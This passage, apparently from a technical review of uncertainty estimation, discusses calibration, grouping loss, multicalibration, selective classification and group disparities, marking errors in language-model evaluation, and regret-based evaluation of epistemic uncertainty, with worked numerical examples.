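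Salem and colleagues attribute the failure to the reasoning prompt, which they say makes the model less confident even when it is right. Lower confidence would explain the drop in coverage, but on its own it would also make the accepted answers more accurate, because the threshold would be stricter. Instead, the error rate nearly tripled, so answers above the threshold must have been less reliable than answers with the same confidence under the default prompt. An evaluator who looked only at coverage could easily have mistaken the change for extra caution. Setting a new threshold on answers to the reasoning prompt reduced the error rate to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions.

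### What recurs and what depends on the data

The most consistent finding is that settings fitted on old data don't work as intended on shifted data. This is true of calibration temperatures on distorted photographs and satellite images, and of confidence thresholds after a change of prompt or question difficulty. The direction of the error is less consistent. Confidence is usually too high when the new data are harder, but a threshold fitted on a harder set can be so strict that the system is useless. At least for Llama on ARC, resetting the threshold with newly labeled data works more reliably than reweighting the old data.

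Several methods that looked worse on clean data did better under strong shift: stochastic variational inference on handwritten digits, Swin-Tiny under cloud, and the Gaussian process on satellite images. Poor calibration on clean data is still not a good sign. Much of the advantage for Swin-Tiny and the Gaussian process may come from lower confidence to begin with, and that advantage would disappear on data where accuracy stayed high.

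How the methods rank depends heavily on the data. Ensembles of complete networks did well on distorted photographs, while ensembles that shared one encoder helped little on satellite images. The usefulness of abstention also depends on the remaining accuracy and on the confidence score. At 59% accuracy, ResNet-50 could still match its original accuracy while answering on more than half of the distorted photographs, whereas the satellite classifiers, at 15% accuracy, could gain almost nothing by rejecting their least confident tenth of predictions. Evaluators comparing a new result with any of these should therefore match the accuracy before judging whether the confidence estimates are better or worse.

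## What good scores can hide

Two classifiers can have the same accuracy, ranking score and calibration error and still give very different confidences to the same test examples. These scores depend only on a pair of values for each example, the confidence and whether the answer was right. If two models produce the same distribution of pairs, any score based only on the pairs is the same for both, however large the test set.

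### Two models with identical scores

Suppose a hospital's patches come in four equally common types. A classifier is right on 95% of type 1, on 75% of types 2 and 3, and on 55% of type 4. Models J and K both use this classifier's answers but attach different confidences to them.

| Type | Correctness probability | Confidence, model J | Confidence, model K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
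| 2 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Each model assigns a confidence of 0.85 to half of the patches and is right on 85% of them. It assigns 0.65 to the other half and is right on 65%, so both models are perfectly calibrated. On a large test set, both also have an AURC of 0.181, a failure AUROC of 0.63 and a Brier score of 0.1775. But their confidences differ by 0.20 on types 2 and 3, and each model's confidence is off from its accuracy by 0.10 on every type.

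A model that reported the four correctness probabilities would also be calibrated, and it would rank better than J, with an AURC of 0.138 and a failure AUROC of 0.70. Someone who built this model would see the improvement in its scores, but could not tell from J's scores alone that such a model is possible. J would produce the same pairs if types 1 and 2 both had a correctness probability of 0.85 and types 3 and 4 both had 0.65. In that case, J's confidences would be right for every patch and no model could rank better.

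The errors affect which patients get a second reading. Suppose a wrong answer is five times as bad as a second reading, so the hospital should accept an answer only if its chance of error is below 20%. J accepts types 1 and 2, K accepts types 1 and 3, and the best policy accepts only type 1. A patient with a type 2 patch gets a second reading under K but not under J, even though the two models have identical test scores.

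Jessica Hullman discussed this kind of multiplicity on a statistics blog in 2024. If a calibrated prediction is all someone knows about a case, they can't do better than to act as if it were true. But a doctor usually knows more than the model, and may have to defend each decision individually. In the example, a pathologist who can tell type 1 from type 2 by eye has good reason to treat two 85% answers differently.

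The models' scores could also differ at a new hospital. If its mix is 40% type 1, 10% type 2, 40% type 3 and 10% type 4, K stays perfectly calibrated while J's calibration error rises to 0.06. But J now ranks better, with a failure AUROC of 0.66 against 0.60 for K. Neither difference appeared in any score from the old hospital.

### Grouping loss

The hidden error in J and K has a name. Grouping loss is the error left in a calibrated model because examples with equal confidence differ in their true probabilities. Let $s$ be the confidence, $r$ the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), $c$ the accuracy among all examples with the same confidence, and $q$ the correctness probability. The Brier score then splits into

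$$\mathbb{E}[(s-r)^2] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(s-c)^2]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(c-q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

For J, this gives $0 + 0.01 + 0.1675 = 0.1775$. We can estimate the calibration loss and the sum of the other two terms from confidences and outcomes, but we can't separate those two terms. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) point out in *Beyond Calibration* that a Brier score of 0.15 may come from nearly perfect probabilities on noisy data or from poor probabilities on data with little noise.

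Recalibration can't reduce grouping loss, because it leaves equal confidences equal. It increases the loss if it merges confidence levels with different accuracies.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues found a way to estimate a lower bound by using the inputs as well as the pairs:

1. Record each test image's confidence, whether the answer was right, and the features that the network computes just before its last layer.
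2. Split the images into two halves with similar confidences, and sort each half into 15 confidence bins.
3. In each bin of the first half, fit a decision tree that uses the features to divide the images into regions with different accuracy.
4. Apply the same regions to the second half, and measure how much accuracy varies between the regions of a bin.
5. Subtract the variation that chance produces in small regions, and the variation that comes from unequal confidences within a bin.

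Accuracy can also vary within a region, and the method does not measure that variation. If a tree separated types 1 and 2 perfectly, the estimate would equal J's full grouping loss at a confidence of 0.85, which is 0.01. If each region contained 20% of the wrong type, the two accuracies would be 91% and 79%, and the estimate would be only 0.0036. The correction for chance matters because sampling noise alone adds about 0.004 to the uncorrected estimate when each region contains 30 images.

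The researchers applied this to image networks trained on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes as paintings, toys, tattoos and so on. They also took BART, a language model that had learned to match questions to five topics, and tested it on those topics and on five new ones.

| Model and test data | Accuracy | Calibration loss | Grouping loss, lower bound | Same bound after recalibration |
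|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Tiny, ordinary ImageNet | 82.1% | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| ConvNeXt Tiny, ImageNet-R | 29.0% | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| ViT L-16, ImageNet-R | 27.4% | 0.096 | 0.044 | 0.043 |
| BART, familiar topics | 88.2% | 0.026 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| BART, new topics | 71.1% | 0.091 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

The researchers fitted the recalibration on one half of each test set, and it removed nearly all of the calibration loss in every row. For ConvNeXt Tiny on ImageNet-R, a grouping loss of 0.039 means that the recalibrated confidence still differs from the probability of being correct by a root-mean-square error of at least 20 percentage points. The calibration loss, which is 0.000, does not measure this error. Among images with the same confidence, sketches tended to be easier than average, while embroidery, cartoons and tattoos tended to be harder.

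The contrast between familiar and shifted data suggests that shift increases grouping loss. The contrast is weaker evidence that the loss on familiar data is small, because the lower bound could also be low if the tree didn't split the data into the right regions.

Pooling different shifts can also hide the loss. For ConvNeXt Large, the bound was 0.030 when every image had the strongest level of artificial snow, but 0.016 when each image had one of 19 distortions chosen at random. Perez-Lebel and colleagues suggest that the errors from different distortions partly cancel. Evaluators who use corrupted images should therefore estimate the loss separately for each distortion.

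### Learning from disagreement

A second model can show where to look. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, consider two models that forecast the same outcome and disagree. Nobody can check either forecast for a single patch, but the patches on which the models disagree form groups, and anyone with enough labels can measure a group's average:

1. Collect the patches on which J's forecast exceeds K's by more than a chosen margin, and separately those on which K's exceeds J's.
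2. Measure the average outcome in each group.
3. If a model's average forecast for a group is clearly off, shift its forecasts there until the average matches.
4. Repeat until the models rarely disagree by more than the margin.

In the example, one group is type 2 and the other is type 3. With 200 labelled patches of type 2, the observed accuracy would usually be within about three points of 75%, which would show that J's 85% and K's 65% are both wrong. After the corrections, both models give the confidences in the second row below.

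| Confidences for types 1 to 4 | Brier score | ECE | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| J: 0.85, 0.85, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.1775 | 0 | 0.63 |
| After reconciling: 0.85, 0.75, 0.75, 0.65 | 0.1725 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| After recalibrating as well: 0.95, 0.75, 0.75, 0.55 | 0.1675 | 0 | 0.70 |

Reconciling improves the Brier score and the ranking but makes ECE worse. Before reconciling, types 1 and 2 were both at the 0.85 level, so J's underconfidence on one offset its overconfidence on the other. Now only type 1 is at that level, and an ordinary calibration check detects the error. An evaluator who looked only at ECE would have rejected the correction, even though it made no forecast worse.

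Roth and colleagues prove that if the models differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on a share $\alpha$ of the population, correcting one model on one of the groups lowers its Brier score by at least $\alpha\varepsilon^2/8$. For a difference of 0.20 on half of the patches, this is 0.0025, which is exactly how much the correction on type 2 lowers J's score. The Brier score can't fall below zero, so the corrections must end. The number of labels needed depends on how closely the models should agree but not on how complicated they are.

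The procedure guarantees that the models end up agreeing, but both can still be wrong. In the example, reconciling alone leaves the errors on types 1 and 4, where J and K agreed from the start. Recalibration then finds the right values only because J and K happened to group the types differently. If K had grouped them as J did, there would have been no disagreement to learn from. The guarantee covers only the population that supplied the labels, so two models that agree at the old hospitals may disagree widely at the new one.

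Roth and colleagues suggest spending more effort on the few cases where models still disagree, for example by asking a panel of experts. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) reports that Du and colleagues extended the procedure so that the models also agree on the best action for each person.

### Calibration within many groups

Evaluators can also choose groups in advance, such as age bands, scanner models or hospitals, and check calibration in each. A model that is calibrated in every chosen group, including overlapping ones, is multicalibrated.

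With many groups, some will look badly calibrated by chance. To account for this, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, divide each group's error by the standard deviation that chance alone would give the group's average difference between outcome and confidence. They measure the error by the range of the group's running total of these differences, as in the cutoff calibration error, and report the result for the worst group.

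If the test set contains 1,000 patches of each type, J's error of 0.10 on type 2 is nearly nine times the noise level of about 0.011. In a group of ten patches, the same error would be smaller than the noise. Guy and colleagues multiply the worst ratio by the noise level of the whole population, which puts the result on the usual scale from 0 to 1. For J, this gives about 0.06, while chance alone would produce an error of around 0.01 over the whole population. The worst of 1,000 groups will still look worse than the worst of ten, so evaluators should simulate the chance level for the full list of groups, as they would for ECE.

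The check can find only errors that vary with recorded information. Guy and colleagues generate groups automatically by picking a variable at random, splitting the data at its median, and repeating this within one of the halves. If no recorded variable separates type 1 from type 2, none of these groups will reveal J's errors.

Multicalibration helps most when a shift changes how common the groups are. A model that is calibrated on each of the four types stays calibrated in any mix of them, as in the earlier example with two types of patch. Guy and colleagues note that good calibration over the whole population doesn't guarantee this. But calibration within groups doesn't protect against changes inside a group. If the new hospital's stain makes type 1 patches harder to classify, the old figure of 95% is wrong there. Multicalibrated models can also disagree about individuals, because calibration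 within a group is still an average over many people.

Rabanser and Papernot describe another check, based on a 2025 result by Gollakota and colleagues that links multicalibration to predicting a model's own loss. The evaluator trains a second model to predict the first model's errors from the inputs. If its predictions are more accurate than the original confidences, those confidences are wrong for some groups. If they are not more accurate, the result is less informative, because a better second model might have succeeded.

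### Error gaps between groups

Abstention lowers the overall error rate if confidence ranks answers reasonably well, but one group may get most of the benefit. Suppose a classifier gives every prediction a confidence of either 0.93 or 0.70 and is calibrated over all patients to within rounding.

| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| All patches | 1,000, with 10% wrong | 1,000, with 20% wrong |
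| Confidence 0.93 | 800, with 2% wrong | 500, with 15% wrong |
| Confidence 0.70 | 200, with 42% wrong | 500, with 25% wrong |

If the hospital accepts only the answers with a confidence of 0.93, the overall error rate falls from 15% to 7%. Across all answers, the error rate for older patients was twice that for younger patients, but among accepted answers it is more than seven times as high. Coverage is also lower for older patients, at 50% compared with 80% for younger patients.

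In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2021), Jones and colleagues found that abstaining can widen accuracy gaps between groups on several image and text datasets. In some cases, abstaining more often made the accepted answers for a group less accurate. This can happen when a classifier relies on a misleading cue and is most confident where the cue fails. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) also list these widening gaps as a risk, and add that an institution could deliberately abstain for people it would rather not serve. They recommend breaking results down by sensitive attributes and documenting what happens to the cases where the classifier abstains.

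Calibrating within each group would give the four cells of the table confidences of 0.98 and 0.58 for younger patients, and 0.85 and 0.75 for older ones. With a threshold of 0.90, the hospital would then accept no answers for older patients. This would eliminate the high error rate among their accepted answers, but all of their patches would have to wait for a pathologist. An evaluation should therefore report coverage as well as selective risk for each group.

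### How much of the gap a better ranking could close

Excess AURC has a different limitation, because part of it can be impossible to remove. At 75% accuracy, a ranking that puts every right answer before every wrong one has an AURC of 0.034, so J's excess AURC is 0.146. Ranking by the true correctness probabilities gives an AURC of 0.138, so a better ranking could remove 0.043 of J's excess. The remaining 0.103 is there because nobody can tell in advance which of the type 4 answers, for example, will be wrong. On real data the best achievable AURC is unknown, so an excess of 0.146 could mean that the confidence is poor or that it is already as good as possible. Repeated labels can help to estimate that best value.

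The bound by Rabanser and Papernot mentioned earlier is an attempt to divide this shortfall into its causes. If $\Delta(c)$ is the gap in selective accuracy between a perfect ranking by outcome and the actual classifier at coverage $c$, the bound is

$$\Delta(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{noise}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$$

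The noise term is the error rate that even the best possible answers would have on the accepted examples. The approximation term should measure how much worse the classifier's answers are than the best possible ones. The other three terms, described earlier, are for poor ranking, small samples and practical problems.

In the version of October 2025, the approximation term can be zero even when a model always picks the less likely label. For two labels, 0 and 1, the term is the average of $|q(x) - p(1|x)|$ over the accepted examples, where $q(x)$ is again the correctness probability. If a model always predicts 1 on data where $p(1|x)$ is always 0.2, its correctness probability is also 0.2, so the approximation term is zero. The noise term is 0.2, and the ranking term is zero because all predictions are equally likely to be right. The bound on the population gap is therefore 0.2. But at any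 coverage up to 20%, a perfect ranking would be 100% accurate, while the model is 20% accurate, so the true gap there is 0.8.

The approximation term can also be high for a model that gives the best possible answers. On the same data, it is 0.6 for such a model, one that always predicts 0.

Using regret instead repairs the bound. Let $m(x)$ be the largest true label probability, $A$ the set of accepted examples, and $A^*$ an equally large set with the highest correctness probabilities. Then, leaving aside sampling error,

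$$\Delta(c) \le \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[q \mid A^*] - \mathbb{E}[q \mid A]}_{\text{ranking}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[m - q \mid A^*]}_{\text{regret}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[1 - m \mid A^*]}_{\text{noise}}$$

The right-hand side sums to $1-\mathbb{E}[q \mid A]$, which is the selective risk. The gap can't be larger than that, because even a perfect ranking is at most 100% accurate. When coverage is no higher than the classifier's accuracy, a perfect ranking reaches 100% accuracy, so the two sides are equal. For the model that always predicts 1, the terms are 0, 0.6 and 0.2, which sum to the true gap of 0.8.

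If J's answers are the best possible ones, so that regret is zero, its gap divides as follows:

| Coverage | Gap | Ranking | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 50% | 0.150 | 0 | 0.150 |
| 75% | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.183 |

At 50% coverage, J accepts types 1 and 2, and no other half of the patches would have a lower expected error rate. J's ranking is therefore the best possible at that coverage, even though all its confidences are wrong by 0.10.

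The flaw leaves much of Rabanser and Papernot's work intact. Their ranking term is sound, and so is their argument that an increasing map can't reduce it. Their experiments mostly measured the whole gap while changing one factor, such as label noise or network size, so they don't rely on the faulty term. But their claim that recalibration with an increasing map reduces the approximation term can't be right, because that term depends only on the model's answers and on which examples it accepts, and such a map changes neither.

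Even with the repaired version, an evaluator can't determine the causes of the gap from an ordinary test set. The evaluator can measure the gap, but dividing it among its causes requires $q$ and $m$ for the examples in $A^*$.

### When the correctness labels are wrong

All the scores depend on knowing which answers were right. A program can reliably check a multiple-choice answer, but language models often answer in free text. Evaluators then mark the answers automatically, for example by counting the words shared with a reference answer or by asking another language model to judge.

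Marking errors unrelated to confidence do little harm when comparing methods. Suppose 70% of the answers are right and the marking is wrong on a random 10% of answers. A true failure AUROC of 0.80 then appears as 0.72. The AUROC of every other confidence score moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the order of the methods stays the same on a large test set.

Marking errors are much worse when they are related to confidence. Suppose a model gives 500 short and 500 long answers, and 70% of each are right. A confidence score that multiplies the probabilities of all the words in an answer gives long answers lower values simply because they have more words. Assume for simplicity that the score depends only on whether an answer is short or long. Its true failure AUROC is 0.5, because short and long answers are equally likely to be right. Now suppose the marking program wrongly fails 40%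 of the correct long answers because they share too little of their wording with a short reference answer. Measured against these marks, the useless score has a failure AUROC of 0.64.

Marking errors also distort measured calibration. A model that was right 70% of the time and reported 70% confidence for every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but its accuracy according to the marks is 56%, so it would seem overconfident by 14 points.

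*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli et al., 2025) showed that answer length distorts comparisons of confidence scores. Language-model judges were the least affected of the marking methods it tested. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Natural Language Generation* (Ielanskyi et al., 2025) found that common marking methods often disagree and therefore rank confidence scores differently. It recommends combining several judges. Evaluators can also mark a random sample by hand to check whether the marking program makes mistakes more often on long answers or on answers with low confidence.

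### When errors have different costs

A wrong answer about a drug dose can do more damage than a wrong answer to an algebra exercise, but AURC and AUGRC count them equally. *UtilityBench* gives each of its 15,000 questions its own penalty, $L$, for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, and refusing a question that has a proper answer loses $C_R = 2$ points. Half of the questions have no proper answer, for example because information is missing, and refusing those earns 1 point.

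For an answerable question, if the answer is right with probability $p$, giving it earns $p-(1-p)L$ on average. Answering therefore beats refusing when

$$p \ge \frac{L-C_R}{1+L}$$

With $C_R=2$, the model should answer only if it is at least 50% sure when $L$ is 5, 86% sure when $L$ is 20 and 97% sure when $L$ is 100. No single confidence threshold suits all three cases, and even perfectly calibrated confidence can rank answers in the wrong order. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being right and would lose 20 points if wrong, while another has a 60% chance and would lose 2. Accepting the first gains 0.9 points on average over refusing, and accepting the second gains 1.8, so a user who can accept only one should take the second, even though it is less certain.

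The benchmark's summary score, UtilityAUC, keeps the responses that the model scores highest, replaces the rest with abstentions, and averages the points over all coverages. It then rescales the average so that 0 is the worst possible value and 1 the best. Results for five of the 20 models are below.

| Model | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions refused | UtilityAUC |
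|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 60.6% | 90.4% | 0.820 |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 61.0% | 88.0% | 0.757 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 60.5% | 82.1% | 0.748 |

GPT-5.6 Sol answered the most questions correctly of the 20 models, but Gemini 3.6 Flash had the highest UtilityAUC. Letting a model reason before answering didn't reliably help. It raised MiMo V2.5's accuracy on answerable questions from 60.5% to 73.7%, but the model then refused only 57.6% of the unanswerable ones, and its UtilityAUC fell to 0.691.

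These results show that accuracy on answerable questions is a poor guide to usefulness when wrong answers have serious consequences. They show less about the effect of some errors being worse than others, because the five models rank in the same order by UtilityAUC and by the share of unanswerable questions they refused. A breakdown by subject gives some evidence that the seriousness of errors matters too. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Gemini 3.6 Flash in subjects where errors had minor consequences, but lost more where the consequences were serious.

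Language models estimated how much harm a mistake on each question would do by comparing questions in sets of four and picking those where a mistake would do the most and the least harm. People checked only a selection. The comparison of the 20 models scored each response 1 for answering and 0 for refusing, without using the models' confidence. It therefore tests when models choose to answer, but not whether their confidence would help a user decide which answers to accept.

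## Checking the two scores where the truth is partly known

Comparing models J and K with the true probabilities would show that both are off by ten points on every patch. To make such a comparison possible, researchers can generate data from a formula that fixes $p(y|x)$ for every input, or ask many people to label the same input and treat the vote shares as the true label probabilities. They can then compare a score that needs only ordinary labels with the quantity it is meant to track.

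### Simulated data

In a simulation, researchers can draw as many training sets as they like from the same source and see how much a model's errors depend on the particular examples in its training set. Jiménez and colleagues did this in *Position* (2025), where they argue that current methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty are incomplete. According to the summary in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026), the methods captured only part of the variance among the trained models and none of their bias.

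Suppose the formula gives a patch a 60% chance of the label "tumour", and networks trained on many simulated datasets predict 75% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Their mean squared error is $0.15^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.025$, and nine tenths of it comes from bias, the gap between 75% and 60%. An ensemble measures only how much its members disagree, so even one that reproduced the full spread of these predictions would miss most of the error. Jiménez and colleagues trace some bias of this kind to regularisation, which stops a network from fitting its training data too closely but can distort the estimates even when the network could represent the true function.

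Researchers can get exact answers from simulated data, but usually only about very simple inputs. Whether a method works on tissue slides depends on what real images look like, so researchers need real labels to test this.

### How much fifty labels can show

CIFAR-10H, the best-known dataset with repeated labels, provides about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. The eight real datasets of the DCIC suite have several labels per image and cover subjects such as microscopy, plankton and tree species. In APPA-REAL, several people guess the age of each face.

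Suppose 30 of 50 people label a patch "tumour". The best estimate of the true label probability is 60%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 45% to 74%. This interval is much narrower than a single label would give, but it includes 50%, so it doesn't settle whether "tumour" is the more probable label. Narrowing it to five points either way would take about 370 labels. Clear-cut inputs need fewer labels. If all 50 people agree, the interval runs from 93% to 100%.

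So fifty labels are enough to show that 95% confidence is wrong for the ambiguous patch, but not to distinguish 55% from 65%. Researchers use these datasets thousands of images at a time, so the errors mostly average out.

### What disagreement between annotators measures

The votes estimate how a particular group of people would label an input, which may not be what the user cares about. In APPA-REAL, for example, the votes concern how old someone looks, so a model could predict them perfectly and still be wrong about people's real ages. If every pathologist overlooks the same rare tumour, the votes assign the correct label a probability of zero.

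A 60/40 split could mean that each annotator is unsure, or that 60% of them consistently apply a lower threshold than the rest. Distinguishing these cases would require repeated labels from the same person. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods, treats the annotation process as part of how the data arise and leaves aside the annotators' own uncertainty. This is reasonable when the task is to predict labels, but it means that carelessness and real ambiguity both count as irreducible uncertainty.

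Researchers can also misuse the votes by reducing them to a majority label. Baan and colleagues objected in 2022 to scoring calibration against the majority label when people disagree. For example, if every patch in a test set has a 60% chance of being labelled "tumour", this scoring would penalise a classifier that correctly reports 60% for each.

| Label used for scoring | Share of answers that count as right | Apparent underconfidence |
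|---|---|---|
| One vote, drawn at random | 60% | 0 points |
| Majority of 3 votes | 65% | 5 points |
| Majority of 50 votes (ties broken at random) | 92% | 32 points |
| Majority of very many votes | 100% | 40 points |

The classifier looks worse as the evaluator collects more labels, even though its probabilities are exactly right. A classifier that reported 100% for every patch would look perfect in the last row. Evaluators who have several votes per input can avoid this problem by scoring against each vote separately or against the vote shares.

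### A score with a known target

Repeated labels are rare, so it matters whether failure AUROC computed from ordinary labels is highest for confidence scores that correctly rank inputs by their chance of error. *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring* (Pignet, Regniez and Klein, 2025) proves that it is, assuming two possible labels and test examples drawn independently from the same distribution as the training data. For a fixed classifier, let $q(x)$ be the probability that its answer is correct for input $x$, so its chance of error is $1-q(x)$. A confidence score reaches the highest possible failure AUROC if and only if it puts almost all inputs in the order of $q(x)$.

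To see why, suppose two patches have correctness probabilities of 0.60 and 0.95. The chance that the first answer is wrong and the second right is $0.40 \times 0.95 = 0.38$, and the chance of the reverse is $0.60 \times 0.05 = 0.03$. When exactly one answer is right, a score that gives the first patch lower confidence will therefore usually rank the right answer above the wrong one. In general, the difference between the two chances equals the difference between the two correctness probabilities, so ordering inputs by $q$ is the best choice for every pair.

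This argument requires only that the answers come from one population and can be marked right or wrong. It therefore also works for more than two labels, and for labelled data from a new hospital, where the target becomes the probability of a correct answer at that hospital. Pignet and colleagues do not cover shifted data.

The theorem doesn't give the highest possible failure AUROC. It also doesn't guarantee that the better of two imperfect scores is closer to the truth in any other sense.

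Pignet and colleagues tested this by computing failure AUROC for many confidence scores and comparing it with how well each score ranked examples by their "true" chance of error. On simulated data consisting of two overlapping clouds of points, the correlation between the two measures was 0.95. On three real datasets, they derived the "true" chances from human votes. The correlation was almost 1 for 116 image models on ImageNet photographs with extra annotations, 0.83 for 70 language models that judged texts, and 0.65 on CIFAR-10H. The last figure may be low because people agree almost completely about most CIFAR-10 images, so a stray vote or two determines much of the "true" order.

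They also propose a second metric, the UQ-C-index, which replaces "right or wrong" with one minus the probability the model assigned to the recorded label. Its target is one minus the probability the model assigned to the label that is truly *most probable*. With two labels, this target exceeds one half exactly when the model picked the less probable one, so a score that ranked cases in this order would reject all avoidable mistakes first. However, the metric can also reach its maximum when confidence carries no information about errors. Suppose every patch has an 80% chance of being a tumour, and the model always answers "tumour" with a confidence drawn at random between 51% and 99%. Softmax confidence then ranks the patches exactly as the target does, but its failure AUROC is 0.5. On CIFAR-10H, the UQ-C-index was almost uncorrelated with how well scores matched the chance of error.

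Pignet and colleagues also state that, for a fixed classifier, an earlier area metric, apparently AURC, is a function of failure AUROC. That is not true of AURC, which can differ between rankings with the same accuracy and failure AUROC, as the ten-prediction examples showed. Their formula gives twice AUGRC instead. Ordering inputs by $q$ still gives the best expected AURC, so their conclusion about the target holds.

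### Risk and regret

Failure AUROC therefore tracks the whole chance of error, including the part that no classifier could avoid. Paplhám and colleagues separate the two. For a given loss and input $x$, let

- $T(x)$ be the **risk**, the expected loss of the model's prediction,
- $A(x)$ be the expected loss of the best possible prediction from the same input, and
- $E(x) = T(x) - A(x)$ be the **regret**.

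$A$ is the true aleatoric part and $E$ is the true epistemic part. Regret depends on the loss. The ambiguous patch had a 60% chance of "tumour". Classifier A answered "tumour" with 95% confidence, and classifier B answered "no tumour" with 70% confidence.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Regret in chance of error | 0 | 0.20 |
| Regret in Brier score, summed over both labels | 0.245 | 0.18 |
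| Regret in log loss | 0.56 | 0.19 |

A gave the better answer but the worse probabilities. An evaluation that reports "regret" without naming the loss could favour either one.

A classifier that abstains can aim for low risk or low regret on the inputs it accepts. Paplhám and colleagues prove what the best rule looks like when a user sets a limit on both and wants the highest coverage. They assume that the average risk and regret are finite, and that the weighted sums below have continuous distributions, so that ties don't matter. Every optimal rule then accepts $x$ when

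$$(1-\lambda)\,A(x) + \lambda\,E(x) \le \tau$$

for some threshold $\tau$ and some weight $\lambda$ between ½ and 1. At $\lambda = ½$ the rule depends only on $A+E$, the total risk, which is ordinary selective classification. At $\lambda = 1$ it depends only on regret.

The proof weights risk by $a$ and regret by $b$. Accepting an input then adds $a(A+E)+bE = aA+(a+b)E$ to the weighted sum, and the best rule accepts the inputs for which this amount is low enough. Dividing by $2a+b$ gives the formula, with $\lambda = (a+b)/(2a+b)$. The weight on $E$ is at least as large as the weight on $A$ because $E$ counts toward both risk and regret.

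Two images from the paper show how the two ends of the $\lambda$ range differ. On the first, people split evenly between "cat" and "dog", and the classifier reports 50% for each. Under log loss, $A$ is 0.69 and $E$ is 0. On the second, everyone says "cat" but the classifier gives it only 55%, so $A$ is 0 and $E$ is 0.60. Selective classification rejects the first image before the second, and the regret task does the reverse. The order changes when $\lambda$ is about 0.54.

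Which end to use depends on what happens after the classifier abstains. Suppose a rejected patch goes to a pathologist who gives the best possible answer from the same pixels, and this review adds a loss of $\delta$. The expected loss is $A+\delta$ for rejecting and $A+E$ for accepting, so only patches whose regret $E$ exceeds $\delta$ are worth sending. If the patch instead goes to a laboratory test that removes all doubt but incurs a loss of $d$, the hospital should send it when $A+E$ exceeds $d$, which is Chow's rule again.

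### Fourteen methods on four tasks

Paplhám and colleagues then tested whether it matters in practice which task researchers use to judge an epistemic estimate. They took fourteen methods from the probly package, including Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles and networks that output a distribution over possible predictions in a single pass. They scored each method's epistemic estimate on four tasks:

1. **Regret.** Reject the inputs with the highest estimates and measure the regret on the rest, using the annotators' votes as the truth.
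2. **Selective classification.** Do the same, but measure the risk.
3. **Out-of-distribution detection.** Use the estimates to tell test images from images of other datasets.
4. **Active learning.** Label the images with the highest estimates, retrain, and measure how much the model improves.

For the first two tasks, they averaged the result over all coverages and rescaled it so that ordering by the true risk or regret scores 0 and a random order scores 1. This rescaling isn't possible with ordinary labels, because the best achievable score is unknown. The table shows the Spearman correlation between the ranking of the methods by regret and their ranking on each of the other tasks, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

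| Ranking compared with regret | CIFAR-10H | DCIC, median | APPA-REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret again, different training run | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Selective classification | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Detecting fairly similar datasets | 0.18 | none used | 0.64 |
| Detecting very different datasets | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Active learning | 0.18 | −0.06 | −0.08 |

(The results use log loss, or absolute error for ages. The DCIC medians leave out three datasets on which even two training runs didn't agree reliably. With fourteen methods, a correlation below 0.53 is compatible with no relation at all.)

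Success at detecting unfamiliar datasets is therefore weak evidence that an estimate finds avoidable errors. On the DCIC datasets, the DDU method was the best detector on average but came fourteenth of fifteen on regret, where its score of 0.95 was close to random. Detection depends only on how common an input is in each dataset, not on whether the classifier gets it right. Active learning is also a poor test, because choosing DCIC images for labelling by their true regret worked less well than choosing them by standard scores from the same network in 79 of 81 comparisons.

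The rankings by regret also need careful interpretation. On CIFAR-10H, an evidential network had the best rescaled score, 0.15, but the highest regret of all fourteen methods before rescaling (0.81, against 0.11 for the best method). Its errors were large, but it ranked them well. It also fell to thirteenth place when the researchers replaced log loss with the Brier score. Across losses, the regret rankings correlated at only 0.25 to 0.44.

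### Why selective classification cannot certify an epistemic estimate

Paplhám and colleagues attribute the agreement between selective classification and regret to the data. On CIFAR-10H, about 69% of the risk was regret, and the test images ranked in nearly the same order by risk as by regret (a correlation of 0.99). Any score that did well on one task therefore had to do well on the other. Evaluators without repeated labels may not be able to assume the same agreement on other datasets.

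Changing only the training labels can break this link. On Treeversity#6, a dataset of tree images, networks trained on one label per image gave rankings that agreed at 0.98. When the researchers trained on the full distribution of votes instead, regret fell from 59% of the risk to 23%, and the agreement fell to 0.25. Two runs of the regret task still agreed at 0.82, so noise doesn't explain the drop. On the Pig dataset, the rankings still agreed at 0.81 after the same change, even though risk and regret correlated at only 0.50.

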